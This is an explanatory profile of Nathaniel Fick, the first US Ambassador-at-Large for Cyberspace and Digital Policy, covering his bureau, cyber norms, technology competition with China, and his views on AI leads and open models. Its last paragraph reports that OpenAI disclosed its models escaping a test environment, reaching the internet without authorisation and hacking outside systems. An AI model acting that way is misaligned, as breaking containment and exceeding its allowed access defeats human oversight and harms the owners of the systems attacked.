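# Nathaniel Fick on AI Diplomacy and US Technology Policy

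## Who is Nathaniel Fick, and what was the office he led?

Nathaniel Fick (born 1977) is an American investor, a former Marine officer and software executive, and the first person to serve as US Ambassador-at-Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy. An ambassador-at-large is responsible for a subject instead of a country, in Fick's case technology. He took office in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. During his term, governments began holding summits on AI, and Fick was one of the people who spoke for the United States at them. His views on AI matter mainly because he had a large part in telling other governments what the United States wanted. He is not an AI researcher, and he wrote no rules for American companies.

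### From the Marines to a software company

Fick studied classics at Dartmouth College and became an infantry officer in the peacetime military of the late 1990s. On 11 September 2001 he was in Australia, training an army unit for peacekeeping in East Timor. He then led one of the first American units in Afghanistan, and in 2003 he commanded a reconnaissance platoon in the invasion of Iraq. His memoir of those years, *One Bullet Away* (2005), became a bestseller.

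He described what he took from the experience in Tools and Weapons' *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024), a podcast interview with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. He said that in his twenties he had lived some of the consequences of failed diplomacy, by which he meant failures of policy and not of working diplomats. He came away convinced that diplomacy "is and must be the nation's tool of first resort", and that military force has a real but later place. He also said that if he had had to give up either his rifle or his radio in Afghanistan, he would have kept the radio, because most of the firepower he could call on was at the other end of it. Fick tells this as a story about communication, but it also fits his later case for alliances, since his platoon's strength depended on the forces it could call for help.

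After earning two graduate degrees at Harvard, Fick was chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, from 2009 to 2012. He then ran Endgame, a cybersecurity firm that by his account had a good product but lacked the leadership team to grow. Under him, Endgame retired its initial product and built new ones. The software company Elastic bought Endgame in 2019, and Fick led Elastic's security business until he entered government.

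While Fick was at Endgame, Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and the fights over encryption set Washington and Silicon Valley against each other. He concluded that companies build the technology. He told Smith that in the 1960s government research money drove innovation and the private economy picked up the benefits, but that this is no longer the case. Companies now employ most of the talent and own most of the systems that need defending, so a government has to work with them to make a workable technology policy.

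Fick suggested that this conviction came from his background. "We're all prisoners to some extent of our own experience," he said on Microsoft's own podcast, just before explaining that protecting America's lead in innovation should be the "North Star" of AI policy, with guardrails also important. The host had no reason to challenge him, but he had told reporters much the same at the Defense Writers Group (2023), where he gave evidence. As a chief executive, he had found talk of "public/private partnership" empty. He changed his mind because of Ukraine, where companies helped the government move its systems to the cloud before the Russian invasion, and software vendors then patched fast enough to blunt Russian cyberattacks.

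### The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy

The State Department set up a small office for cyber issues in 2011, and the first Trump administration dismantled it in 2017. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that Congress created to propose a national strategy for cyberspace, then suggested a full bureau. Trump's officials began work on a bureau limited to security but left office before finishing it. The Biden administration opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) in April 2022.

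Fick had his confirmation hearing before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 3 August 2022. He told the senators he could imagine a future in which every credible candidate to lead an American embassy would have to show some understanding of technology. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 15 September. Within days he was in Bucharest gathering votes for the American candidate to lead the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and she won the election.

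Fick told the Defense Writers Group that CDP worked on cybersecurity, digital policy and emerging technology. Digital policy covered the physical internet (cables, data centres, satellites and wireless networks), and emerging technology covered the diplomacy of AI, quantum science and biotechnology. An office for digital freedom worked across all three areas to keep their policies tied to human rights. The bureau's work included helping Albania after Iranian hackers knocked out its government's online services in the summer of 2022. Fick flew to Tirana, the United States provided $25 million in cyber assistance, and Microsoft engineers and American diplomats worked with the Albanians to restore the services.

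The bureau was small for this remit. Fick counted 115 staff in April 2023 and expected about 30 more. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a budget of about $24 million and 108 positions for both 2023 and 2024. The two counts may use different definitions of staff. But the department asked for only two more positions for 2025, so the growth Fick expected seems to have come slowly, if at all.

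AI fit awkwardly into this structure. In January 2023 the department opened a separate Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology to cover AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. According to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*, Seth Center, the deputy envoy who built the office, was to report to the Deputy Secretary of State through Fick. According to Love-Grayer's testimony, the office reported directly to the Secretary. The reporting line may have changed, or the practice may have differed from the organization chart. Fick did oversee the office at its start, and CDP officials told the GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's where AI policy met internet governance. At least two State Department offices, as well as the White House, therefore conducted American AI diplomacy in these years, and Fick was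 only partly responsible for it.

### Norms, voluntary commitments and treaties

Much of Fick's work was getting governments and companies to make promises, which differ in who makes them and what happens if they are broken.

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, open for signature since 2001, has 78 parties. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. A government that violates one can expect criticism and perhaps retaliation, but the violation alone breaks no law. In AI policy, voluntary commitments are promises made by companies, such as the safety and security promises that leading AI developers made to the White House in 2023, which also had no legal force.

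Fick preferred norms to new treaties for cyberspace. He told the Defense Writers Group that existing international law already applied online, and that Russia and China "would love for us to start fresh" because that would also reopen human rights law. He thought the existing norms were an underrated achievement. Over more than twenty years, diplomats at the UN had worked out a framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and every member state had endorsed it. He challenged the reporters to name another issue on which every member state could agree.

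At a hearing in November 2023, Senator James Risch, a Republican, asked whether anybody thought China or Russia would voluntarily follow norms against their own interest, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Fick replied that the State Department was "not naive". He had conceded most of the point that April, when he told the Defense Writers Group that rival governments generally cared little for such norms, including the ones they had signed up to. His remedy was deterrence. He argued that other states had stolen American companies' secrets and interfered in elections by digital means because they got away with it, and that the United States had to stop letting them. On this view, a norm gives a government a firm basis for an accusation and makes it easier for others to join in, but restraint has to come from deterrence.

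Risch pointed to Russia's failure to obey the UN's simplest mandate, which is not to abuse a neighbour. But that mandate is in the UN Charter, a treaty, and its legal force did not protect Ukraine either. His example is therefore a stronger argument against trusting Russia's word in any form than against norms. New treaties are also hard to get. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a new cyber treaty is "extremely unlikely to advance" in the UN's new forum for these talks, which decides by consensus, though Russia could still try the General Assembly.

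Russia had taken that route before, with the UN cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The State Department's law enforcement bureau, rather than Fick's CDP, led for the United States on it. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), the Republican subcommittee chairman, Keith Self, said that the department's agreement to the treaty had conflicted with CDP's recommendations, and he questioned how much authority CDP really had.

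### Building something to outlast him

Fick, a political appointee, called himself "a short-timer" and put much of his effort into the incentives of career diplomats. His model was the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required officers to serve in a joint post, alongside other branches of the military, before they could be promoted to general or admiral. Fick said that the weakest officers had hidden in those jobs until retirement before the law passed, and that the best ones competed for them afterwards.

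In April 2023 he obtained a Foreign Service skill code for technology, so that diplomats who spend a couple of years in a designated technology post get credit for it on their records. There was also an annual cash award for technology diplomacy. By January 2024 the department had adopted the idea from his confirmation hearing and added knowledge of the field to its criteria for selecting ambassadors, as Love-Grayer confirms. It is hard to know how much that criterion counted in actual selections.

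Training was the most measurable part of the plan. CDP set up a course at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school in Arlington, Virginia. Fick spoke to every class and told them he wanted diplomats, not engineers. He argued that nobody at State would use not understanding China as an excuse, and that technology should be no different. In February 2023 he aimed to have a trained officer in "every mission in the world that matters" within two years. By April he had widened the target to every embassy by the end of 2024. CyberScoop's *US plans to boost tech diplomats deployed to embassies* put the number of embassies at 168.

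It is uncertain whether Fick met this goal. Shortly before the November 2024 election, he said that CDP had trained more than 200 officers, and by March 2025 a bureau official had told the GAO that the number was over 250. Both figures exceed 168, but they count people trained. Diplomats change posts, and a large embassy may have two or three trained officers while a small one has none. Love-Grayer restates the target and gives the training figure but doesn't say that every embassy was covered, and apparently nobody has published proof that it was.

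According to Livesay (2024), in *State Dept.'s Fick*, Fick thought CDP should instead be evaluated on how prepared diplomats were to help with cyber and digital matters. There is only a little evidence about this. Not So Foreign Policy's *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an essay by a former State Department employee, cites a journalist's finding that diplomats sent home more reports about their host countries' technology plans after taking the course.

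### What happened to the bureau, and to Fick

When Fick started, Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* warned that nothing stopped a later administration from dismantling his office, CDP. Congress then wrote the office into law, but that protected it less than one might have hoped.

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that moved CDP from the deputy secretary's supervision to the department's economic wing. On 11 July the department fired nine to eleven CDP staff, Cybersecurity Dive reported, including five of the eight people who handled relations with individual countries and regions. The cybersecurity division moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, and the digital freedom office in effect closed. The department also fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office for emerging technology. CDP had expected to take in AI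 specialists and quantum scientists from other parts of State, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025), but the same cuts largely eliminated their offices.

The department defended the closures by saying that many of the offices were duplicative or had outlived their purpose. The GAO had already recorded unclear roles and shared subjects among State's technology offices, so there was some overlap, but it is harder to see how dividing CDP would help. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that cyber and digital issues depend on one another and that separate reporting chains were "a recipe for turf wars". Painter had built the earlier office, so he was not neutral, but he seems right on this point.

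Fick's post stayed empty for more than eighteen months. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, an official from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, by 51 votes to 47. Senators were voting on more than 70 nominees at once, so the contrast with Fick's voice vote means little. Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence the job still carried. Diplomats who took Fick's course still have their training, but the Washington office that supports them is now much weaker.

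Fick went back to investing. Cerberus, an investment firm with about $70 billion in assets, named him chief strategy officer for equities on 3 December 2025 (Cerberus 2025). His work there includes a fund strategy for supply chains that matter to national and economic security. In February 2026 he also rejoined CNAS as a distinguished senior fellow in its technology programme. CNAS (2026) describes the companies he invests in as "critical to national security and resilience".

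Fick's new job at Cerberus affects how to read his recent statements. In the interview with Smith, he advised discounting people who are "patently talking their own book", and that advice now applies to him. Dartmouth's *Nathaniel Fick ’99 Discusses Cyber Threats, Military Career* (2025) reports that he called for voluntary commitments from technology companies and a robust industrial policy in a talk at his old college three weeks before the Cerberus announcement. Government support for strategic industries could well benefit the kind of company Cerberus buys. But he was already urging the government to sustain and defend American strengths in technology in April 2023, when he was a public official. The new job explains little of a recent statement that repeats what he argued in office, though a new view that suited his investments would deserve more suspicion.

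## How did he think the United States should compete with China in technology?

Fick's argument about China starts from a claim about national power. He told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023 that GDP and military capacity, the usual measures of that power, are "increasingly downstream" of the ability to innovate in technology. He compared that ability to geography and demography, which change slowly and limit what any government can do. If he was right, a country can fall behind in a technology years before its economy or armed forces weaken as a result.

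### How the West lost its lead in wireless networks

His main evidence was the history of mobile phone networks. In the early 1990s, the United States, Western Europe and South Korea had a lead that felt unassailable, with companies such as Motorola, Lucent, Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung. Then Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, overtook them around the world. Fick blamed stolen intellectual property, Chinese subsidies and Western inattention. In *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023), a Council on Foreign Relations public lecture, he said that two decades of state support for Huawei had squeezed its competitors' profit margins. Those companies then cut their research budgets, their products fell behind, and some went out of business.

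Fick expected China to repeat this in other fields. He said the thought of it happening in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things by changing their genes, "gives me chills". He also worried about AI, where he thought an early lead compounds.

The Huawei story supports a slightly different conclusion from Fick's. By his own account, the Western companies lost on price first and fell behind in research afterwards. They could innovate, but their governments did not protect them from a subsidised rival. Fick seems to have partly accepted this. In the same lecture he offered a "personal hypothesis" that the era of laissez-faire technology policy was ending, and pointed to export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor production.

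The trusted vendors Fick named, meaning suppliers free of a rival government's control, were mainly Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, none of which is American. He called himself a champion of the two Nordic firms, so he wanted the United States to regain a lead that it would share with its allies. He also thought this lead depended on immigration, and said at Dartmouth in November 2025 that the country could not win a technology competition over time without a steady stream of people coming to build companies.

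### The free network and the stadium

Fick concluded that the United States had neither the capacity nor the political will to match Chinese spending across the developing world. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he described a trusted vendor that bids $400 million for a network while Huawei offers one for free and adds a football stadium. "We're playing market economics, they're playing geopolitics," he said, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*. He named no country in that remark, and the figures may be illustrative.

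He thought the choice of network supplier mattered because everything else runs over the network. He said a government could spend its whole budget on securing software and data and still end up sending perfectly secure traffic to Beijing. The choice also mattered militarily, because in a crisis the United States would have to communicate with allies such as the Philippines over whatever equipment they had installed.

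Fick was left with persuasion as the way to win over the "hedging states", countries that deal with both the United States and China rather than choose between them. He said that telling a small country in Southeast Asia "you're with us or you're against us" worked no better than it did with his teenage daughters. He preferred to talk about what technology could do for a country's health care, schools and transport. A small state under China's influence could then choose an open and secure network without appearing to take orders from Washington.

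Fick conceded that Western telecom vendors could rarely beat Huawei's upfront price. He asked buyers to consider the cost over the life of the network, including upgrades, support, political risk and the conditions attached to Chinese loans. He also said that his colleagues were working on ways to finance trusted equipment, and that many countries had become disillusioned with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending.

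This is a good argument for a buyer who plans ten years ahead, but a weaker one for a minister who faces an election next year and can open a stadium before then. Price is a problem for richer countries too. Fick pointed out that the hotel that hosts the Munich Security Conference had Huawei equipment on its roof. He said allies had plans to replace such equipment, but these ran into "budgetary and operational realities".

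### Why he opposed a club of democracies

Some academics and think tanks wanted a "T12", a new alliance of about a dozen technologically advanced democracies. Fick saw the appeal of the idea, which he called simple and clean, but he thought such a body would spend its time on questions of membership and force hedging states into the choice they were trying to avoid. He also objected that governments love to create organisations but never close the old ones, and that each one takes money and time from the rest.

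He wanted to bring technology into existing organisations. His example was the Global Forum on Technology, which the United States and Britain launched within the secretariat of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Dozens of countries could discuss new technologies there at an early stage, and Fick hoped synthetic biology would be one of the first topics.

The OECD fits only part of his argument. It is broader than a club of twelve, but it does not include India, Brazil or Indonesia, the kind of countries he most wanted to reach. The UN does include them. Fick found it frustrating but insisted on staying active there, because rivals stepped in whenever the United States withdrew. He acknowledged that a broad group has more legitimacy but is usually slower and sometimes less effective.

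### From the end of the global internet to digital solidarity

Fick had endorsed a similar view before he took office. He and Jami Miscik of the consulting firm Kissinger Associates chaired the Council on Foreign Relations task force that produced *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). Adam Segal, a scholar of China and technology, wrote the text. The 25 members endorsed its general thrust, though not necessarily every finding.

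The task force wrote in its report that "the era of the global internet is over." For thirty years American officials had assumed that other governments would accept an open internet or suffer for refusing it. But China and Russia had built effective controls, and democracies had added their own. India alone had suspended internet access as many as 164 times in 2019 and 2020. The council had sponsored an earlier report on defending the open internet, and Segal (2022) wrote in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality* that the American position had worsened significantly in the nine years between the two reports.

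The task force wanted Washington to give up trying to save the global internet and instead build a coalition for trusted flows of data. It explicitly did not want an alliance of democracies. Some sixty countries had just signed an American-backed Declaration for the Future of the Internet, but Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had stayed out. The members thought a digital trade bloc might draw in Brazil and India, even though talk of democracy had not. They also proposed a bargain with Europe, in which the United States would adopt compatible privacy rules and European governments would stop forcing companies to store data locally.

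Congress later told Fick's bureau to prepare an international strategy, and Segal joined the State Department to write it. Secretary of State Antony Blinken unveiled it at a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco on 6 May 2024, according to CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*. The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) is organised around digital solidarity, which the department described as "a willingness to work together on shared goals", with countries aiding one another and helping less prepared partners develop their own skills and defences. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), Segal said he meant the phrase as a contrast to digital sovereignty, the Russian and Chinese view that a state should keep data at home and control its own internet. He added that the United States gains when its allies innovate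 too, and that it would not be great if the top ten AI companies were all American.

Both documents call for a coalition that extends beyond democracies and for more help to developing countries. They differ mainly in tone and in what the United States offers. The task force described a policy that had failed, while the department again spoke of an open and interoperable internet. The task force centred its coalition on a trade agreement, whereas the department's definition of digital solidarity centres on assistance.

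The tone probably changed partly because these are different kinds of documents. It is much easier for a think tank than for a secretary of state to say that American policy has failed. Segal also had to address comments from 18 other agencies, and at times he could no longer remember why they were arguing over a word. The 2022 report may therefore better reflect how serious Fick thought the problem was.

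The task force had warned that the lack of a comprehensive American privacy law undercut Washington's ability to lead abroad. Fick agreed, though he could do little about it, and he welcomed President Biden's January 2023 call for such a law. Nextgov's *US Cyber Diplomat Calls for Bolstering American Advantage in Global Tech Policy* reported that he described the fact that a country's domestic policies do not always strengthen its foreign policy as an uncomfortable reality of diplomacy.

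### Albania, Costa Rica and the aid fund

Albania was the first large test of this approach. The United States had long encouraged governments to move their services online, partly to reduce corruption, and Albania had done so with a portal called e-Albania, where people could register to vote, get a driving licence and pay taxes. Albania had also given refuge to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group that had been based in Iraq. The Iranian attack in the summer of 2022 was retaliation for that, and Fick said the Iranians "just thumped" the Albanians.

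Fick stood in Tirana's main square with Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, and Yuri Kim, the ambassador to Albania, and they reminded Iran that Albania belonged to NATO. They also came to organise help. Alongside the $25 million in American aid, private companies worked with the Albanian government to restore e-Albania and install basic protections. Albania appointed a national cyber coordinator, and longer-term work on its defences began.

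Fick helped Albania, a small country, because he thought risk spreads across connected systems, so a weak member can expose the rest of an alliance. The aid clearly helped Albania recover, but it is much harder to know whether the warning in the square changed anything in Tehran.

Costa Rica asked for American help after Conti, a Russian-affiliated ransomware gang, attacked it in 2022. Its government then firmly backed trusted vendors and hosted a conference to recommend them to its neighbours. In CyberScoop's *Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*, Fick called the country "a really interesting test case" and said its stance was raising its profile with companies moving their supply chains. It is his best example of aid leading a country to choose the kind of network he wanted, but it is only one country, and the claim about companies is his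 own.

Besides the move to the cloud and the fast software patches, Fick drew a lesson from the use of satellite links in Ukraine. They kept people connected when Russia destroyed the towers, and he thought they could matter in Taiwan, Iran and North Korea as well, according to FCW's *U.S. cyberspace ambassador lays out technology’s role in geopolitical contests*.

These cases convinced Fick that he needed a separate aid fund. Existing programmes moved too slowly to respond to a cyberattack, and many could not legally support the military and police units that handle cybersecurity in other countries. Congress created the Digital Connectivity and Related Technologies Fund in 2023 with $50 million, and the bureau was spending from it by 2024. The Cyber Post reported that the bureau's foreign aid accounts grew from $17 million to more than $90 million, including money from the CHIPS Act.

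Even so, $50 million is one eighth of the single bid in Fick's Huawei example. He told CyberScoop that he wanted "a multiple increase", but he never proposed to give every country what Albania got. He argued that a little spending on cybersecurity earned an unusually large return in foreign policy, and that some of the most useful help, such as a ready-made security plan for a bank or a railway, cost almost nothing. That is a fair defence of the fund as emergency aid, but it doesn't explain how the United States could compete with a free network, since a country can't build a national 5G system from ready-made plans.

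In March 2023 the State Department also used CHIPS Act money to launch the International Technology Security and Innovation (ITSI) Fund for making semiconductor supply chains and telecommunications networks more secure. Fick accepted that moving supply chains would raise costs. He made the same case about undersea cables. Companies had laid them along the cheapest and most efficient routes at least twenty years earlier, and he said governments now had to ask whether those routes were safe.

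### The "deterrent hole"

Aid makes a country harder to attack but does little to deter attackers. Fick said that the United States was in a 25-year-old "deterrent hole" because its adversaries had done things in cyberspace that they would never have tried with physical force. He disagreed with security specialists who believe that deterrence cannot work in cyberspace. He told CyberScoop that behind every connection is a person who weighs what they could gain or lose, so the diplomatic and military responses that restrain physical attacks should work online too.

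Most cyberattacks are too minor to count as armed attacks, so governments have to rely on sanctions, courts and public blame, all of which require naming the culprit. Investigators had become good at identifying attackers, but many governments were still afraid to name them, and Fick spent much of his diplomatic effort persuading allies to do so.

His task force gave reasons to doubt that this was enough. It found that indictments and sanctions had not stopped state-backed hackers, and that blaming a government without responding effectively made the United States "look hapless". The most encouraging case was in 2015, when American officials threatened sanctions before a visit by Xi Jinping. Xi and President Obama then agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked in February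 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The first count came well before the agreement, so other factors may explain part of the fall. By December 2018, American prosecutors were charging Chinese hackers over another huge campaign. The episode fits Fick's view that Beijing responds to consequences, but it also suggests the effect wears off.

When his former teacher Joseph Nye asked in 2023 whether there was still room for norms, Fick answered that they gave American positions moral authority. But adversaries ignore norms, and Segal, in the Hoover interview, also pointed to a gap in their wording. The norm on critical infrastructure forbids interference in peacetime. In the Volt Typhoon operation, Chinese hackers placed malicious software in American infrastructure for possible use in a war, and China could say that it had not interfered yet. Segal noted that American officials called the operation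 dangerous and escalatory but did not say that it broke a norm. This is a more serious problem for Fick than ordinary cheating, because norms were supposed to let the United States accuse countries of breaking them.

Fick still preferred existing law to new cyber treaties. He thought the just war principles of proportionality and protection of civilians already covered cyberattacks. He said the United States should not threaten civilian infrastructure and did not do so. But Segal said of critical infrastructure that "there's no doubt that the US does the same thing" as China, and outsiders cannot check either claim.

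The task force opposed cyber arms control because inspectors cannot count hidden flaws in software the way they can count missiles. It made one exception, recommending talks with China and Russia on keeping hackers out of nuclear command systems, where a government could mistake spying for the start of an attack.

Fick said in 2023 that he kept a channel open to Chinese officials, but the Biden administration avoided direct talks with Beijing on cyber issues for most of its term, which Segal regretted. Blinken raised the subject in one of his last meetings with the Chinese, on a trip Fick joined, and the two sides planned further discussions. After leaving office, Fick sounded less interested in talking. When a moderator at Dartmouth asked him how to manage competition without conflict, he called technology the battleground and said China was stealing intellectual property, collecting Americans'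 personal data and establishing access to critical infrastructure.

### Spyware, ransomware, internet freedom and cybercrime

Other offices led several efforts that people associate with Fick's bureau. The White House wrote the March 2023 order restricting the government's use of commercial spyware, phone-hacking software that companies sell to governments. Fick praised the order for setting general criteria instead of listing banned companies, since a listed company can change its name. His former bureau was still working on international spyware agreements in April 2025, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025).

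The White House also founded and ran the Counter Ransomware Initiative. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2023) reports that nearly all member governments pledged at the 2023 meeting not to pay ransoms. Fick mainly helped victims such as Costa Rica. The initiative has outlasted the administration that created it. Foreign Policy's *Cyberdefense Enters a Dangerous New Phase* (2026) reports that it has 74 members and met in Singapore in October 2025, its first annual meeting outside Washington. Segal thought it was a success because other countries had taken over much of the work.

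The State Department's human rights bureau handled the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends internet freedom, and Fick's staff supplied expertise. Fick knew that some people doubted his interest in internet freedom, and he said in CyberScoop's *From ‘Generation Kill’ to driving digital diplomacy* that as a military man and former security executive he had to prove his credibility on it. His bureau also had doubts about the UN Cybercrime Convention, which the department's law enforcement bureau negotiated, and these fitted his general dislike of new treaties. The law enforcement bureau was also paying to help developing countries join the older Budapest Convention, as Love-Grayer told Congress.

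### What survived in 2025 and 2026

The aid work suffered first, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025. The Cyber Post said the freeze brought CDP essentially to a standstill just after it had begun to spend its new money. The team that manages cyber aid stayed in the bureau after the July cuts, but one person told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear whether the programme for responding quickly to attacks would remain effective. The administration also dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and by March 2026 it was rebuilding foreign aid at a fraction of its former size, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID's Size* (2026). Hedging states now have less reason to expect any American offer.

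Segal predicted in January 2025 that the new administration would drop digital solidarity but keep the campaign for trusted networks, which Trump's officials had pursued in his first term. He expected Secretary of State Marco Rubio to support the campaign. In 2024 the State Department had called China the "broadest, most active, and most persistent" cyber threat to American networks. The administration's 2026 cyber strategy is less direct about the reason for such a campaign and names no adversary. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* suggests the omission may have been deliberate, ahead of meetings between Trump and Xi.

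## How powerful and how dangerous did he think AI was?

Fick thought a lead in AI would be harder to overcome than the lead in wireless networks that the West lost to Huawei. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reporter at the Defense Writers Group asked him whether AI was helping cyberattackers more than defenders. Instead of answering directly, he said that AI differs from every other new technology because of its "generative quality". He meant that, unlike a great new firewall, a capable AI system helps people build a more capable one. He argued that an early advantage therefore compounds, and that a country that starts behind may be unable to catch up.

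### Does an early lead compound?

Ordinary exponential growth does not make a lead any safer, so this argument requires something more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader starts with a capability of 2 and a follower with 1, and both double every year. After four years they are at 32 and 16. The leader is still twice as capable, and the follower is still one year behind.

Fick's claim needs a stronger assumption, which is that better AI also speeds up the rate of improvement. Suppose each side's yearly growth rate is 10% times its own capability, compounded continuously, so that the leader starts out growing at 20% a year and the follower at 10%. Capability C then grows by 0.1 × C² a year, and a side that began at C₀ reaches C₀ / (1 − 0.1 × C₀ × t) after t years. After four years the leader stands at 10 and the follower at about 1.7, so a twofold advantage has become sixfold. (The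 formula sends the leader to infinity in year five, so it cannot describe anything real for long.)

But the follower's delay is the same in this case too. The follower takes five years to reach 2, where the leader began, and then moves along the same path, reaching 10 in year nine, five years after the leader. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those five years to stop the follower. The delay shrinks if the follower can learn from the leader by reading its research, hiring its people or stealing its models. Fick knew about the risk of theft. In November 2023 he told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that there was "a very real threat to the security of our most advanced AI systems", according to the official hearing record, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

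By late 2026 there was good evidence for the mechanism he described. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts they recruited. As Fick predicted, AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

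The gap has not widened, though. At the Aspen Security Forum, Kent Walker of Google called American and Chinese models "neck and neck" and said that a few years earlier he would have put the Americans years ahead. Google may have an interest in Washington believing that the race is close, but the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the best public American ones.

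So Fick seems to have been right about the mechanism but, so far, wrong about the gap. His argument could still prove correct, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, and AI has been doing serious AI research for only a short time. If progress speeds up, a delay of a few months may also matter much more than it does now.

### If AI will spread anyway

In the same answer in April 2023, Fick said there was "a very limited ability to constrain the proliferation of these capabilities globally". This seems to conflict with the idea of a lead that nobody can close, but both claims can be true if followers get everything the leader has, only later, as in the example. The size of the lead matters for competition between countries, while the danger of misuse depends on how capable the follower's model is, because a criminal gang with last year's model can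 do whatever that model could do last year.

Fick went further at the Senate hearing, where he called it "an uncomfortable reality" that controlling access to these technologies was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons while isolated, poor and under sanctions, and that developing sophisticated software would be a lot easier.

Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's chairman, asked what protection the United States had against governments that ignored the rules. Fick's first answer was to "run faster", and he also named export controls on advanced chips and shaping norms. Running faster helps the United States win, but it doesn't stop others from using a less advanced model to cause harm. Export controls restrict what others can get, and they fit his view better than they might seem to, because a government can stop a shipment of chips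 far more easily than a file.

In August 2024, Fick told The Washington Times (2024) that the administration wanted AI to spread globally without falling into the hands of troublemakers. His earlier comments to the senators about software give little reason to think any government could do this.

### Drones and the atomic bomb

Fick's remedy was to agree on norms early, a lesson he drew from drones. Around 2010, when by his account the United States had a monopoly on drone technology, he had argued that it should set norms it would be willing to live by once other countries had drones too. He told the reporters that they could argue about whether Washington had done that, but later in the same session he called drones a "visceral example of what not to do".

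The analogy makes sense because the country that is ahead gives something up by accepting a limit, so others have more reason to believe it. Fick also insisted that "we have to live by what we say". But a government with a monopoly has the least reason to limit itself, especially if it accepts his argument that leads compound. It is then unlikely to give up even a month of its lead for the sake of a norm.

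Two months later he spoke with more urgency. At the Hudson Institute in June 2023, according to The Record, he said the United States had less than a year to set up a structure for governing generative AI, or people would abuse it to spread disinformation, inflict violence and carry out cyberattacks. "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957," he said. The United States built and used the first atomic bombs in 1945. He presumably chose 1957 because governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency that year. The agency now inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

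The comparison is good on timing. By 1957 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the agency came long after the American monopoly had ended. But the delay was mainly due to Moscow's rejection of Washington's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, not to slowness. Inspectors can also count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Fick's remark about North Korea suggests that software would be much harder to police, so an AI agency founded on time might still have had little to inspect.

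His deadline passed in June 2024. By then the White House had an executive order and a set of promises from companies, but Congress had passed no general law on AI. People did abuse the technology in the ways he listed, but governments could still regulate it after that summer and have continued to write rules. The deadline is probably best read as a way to hurry his audience, because he gave no reason for choosing one year over two or three.

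### The "fifth model"

At Hudson, Fick named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main American companies working on AI and, in The Record's paraphrase, described their models as capable and trustworthy. He feared a "fifth model" that would either come from a less trustworthy company or be open sourced. In August 2024, he told The Washington Times that the State Department planned to meet the same four companies at the UN.

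Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model the month after Fick spoke. The four companies were also not clearly distinct from the rest. A 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed Google, Microsoft and Meta among the developers that had published model weights, though not always for their most advanced models.

Fick's own administration did not share his alarm, at least not yet. According to Fortune (2024), the same report found no need at that point to restrict companies from making key parts of powerful AI systems widely available. That finding was about the models of the day and left room for later limits, so it does not show that Fick was wrong in 2023. But it does mean the "fifth model" was his personal worry and never became American policy.

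The worry looks stronger in late 2026. In October the Chinese company Moonshot, which is outside Fick's circle of trust, released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and by early December it led the open-weight models on one widely used index. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web (October 2026), this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

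He was less prepared for trouble from the companies he trusted. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into outside systems. CNAS (2026), the think tank Fick had rejoined that February, called it the first publicly known incident of its kind and a warning shot. Trusting a company's intentions is not much help here, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant this to happen.

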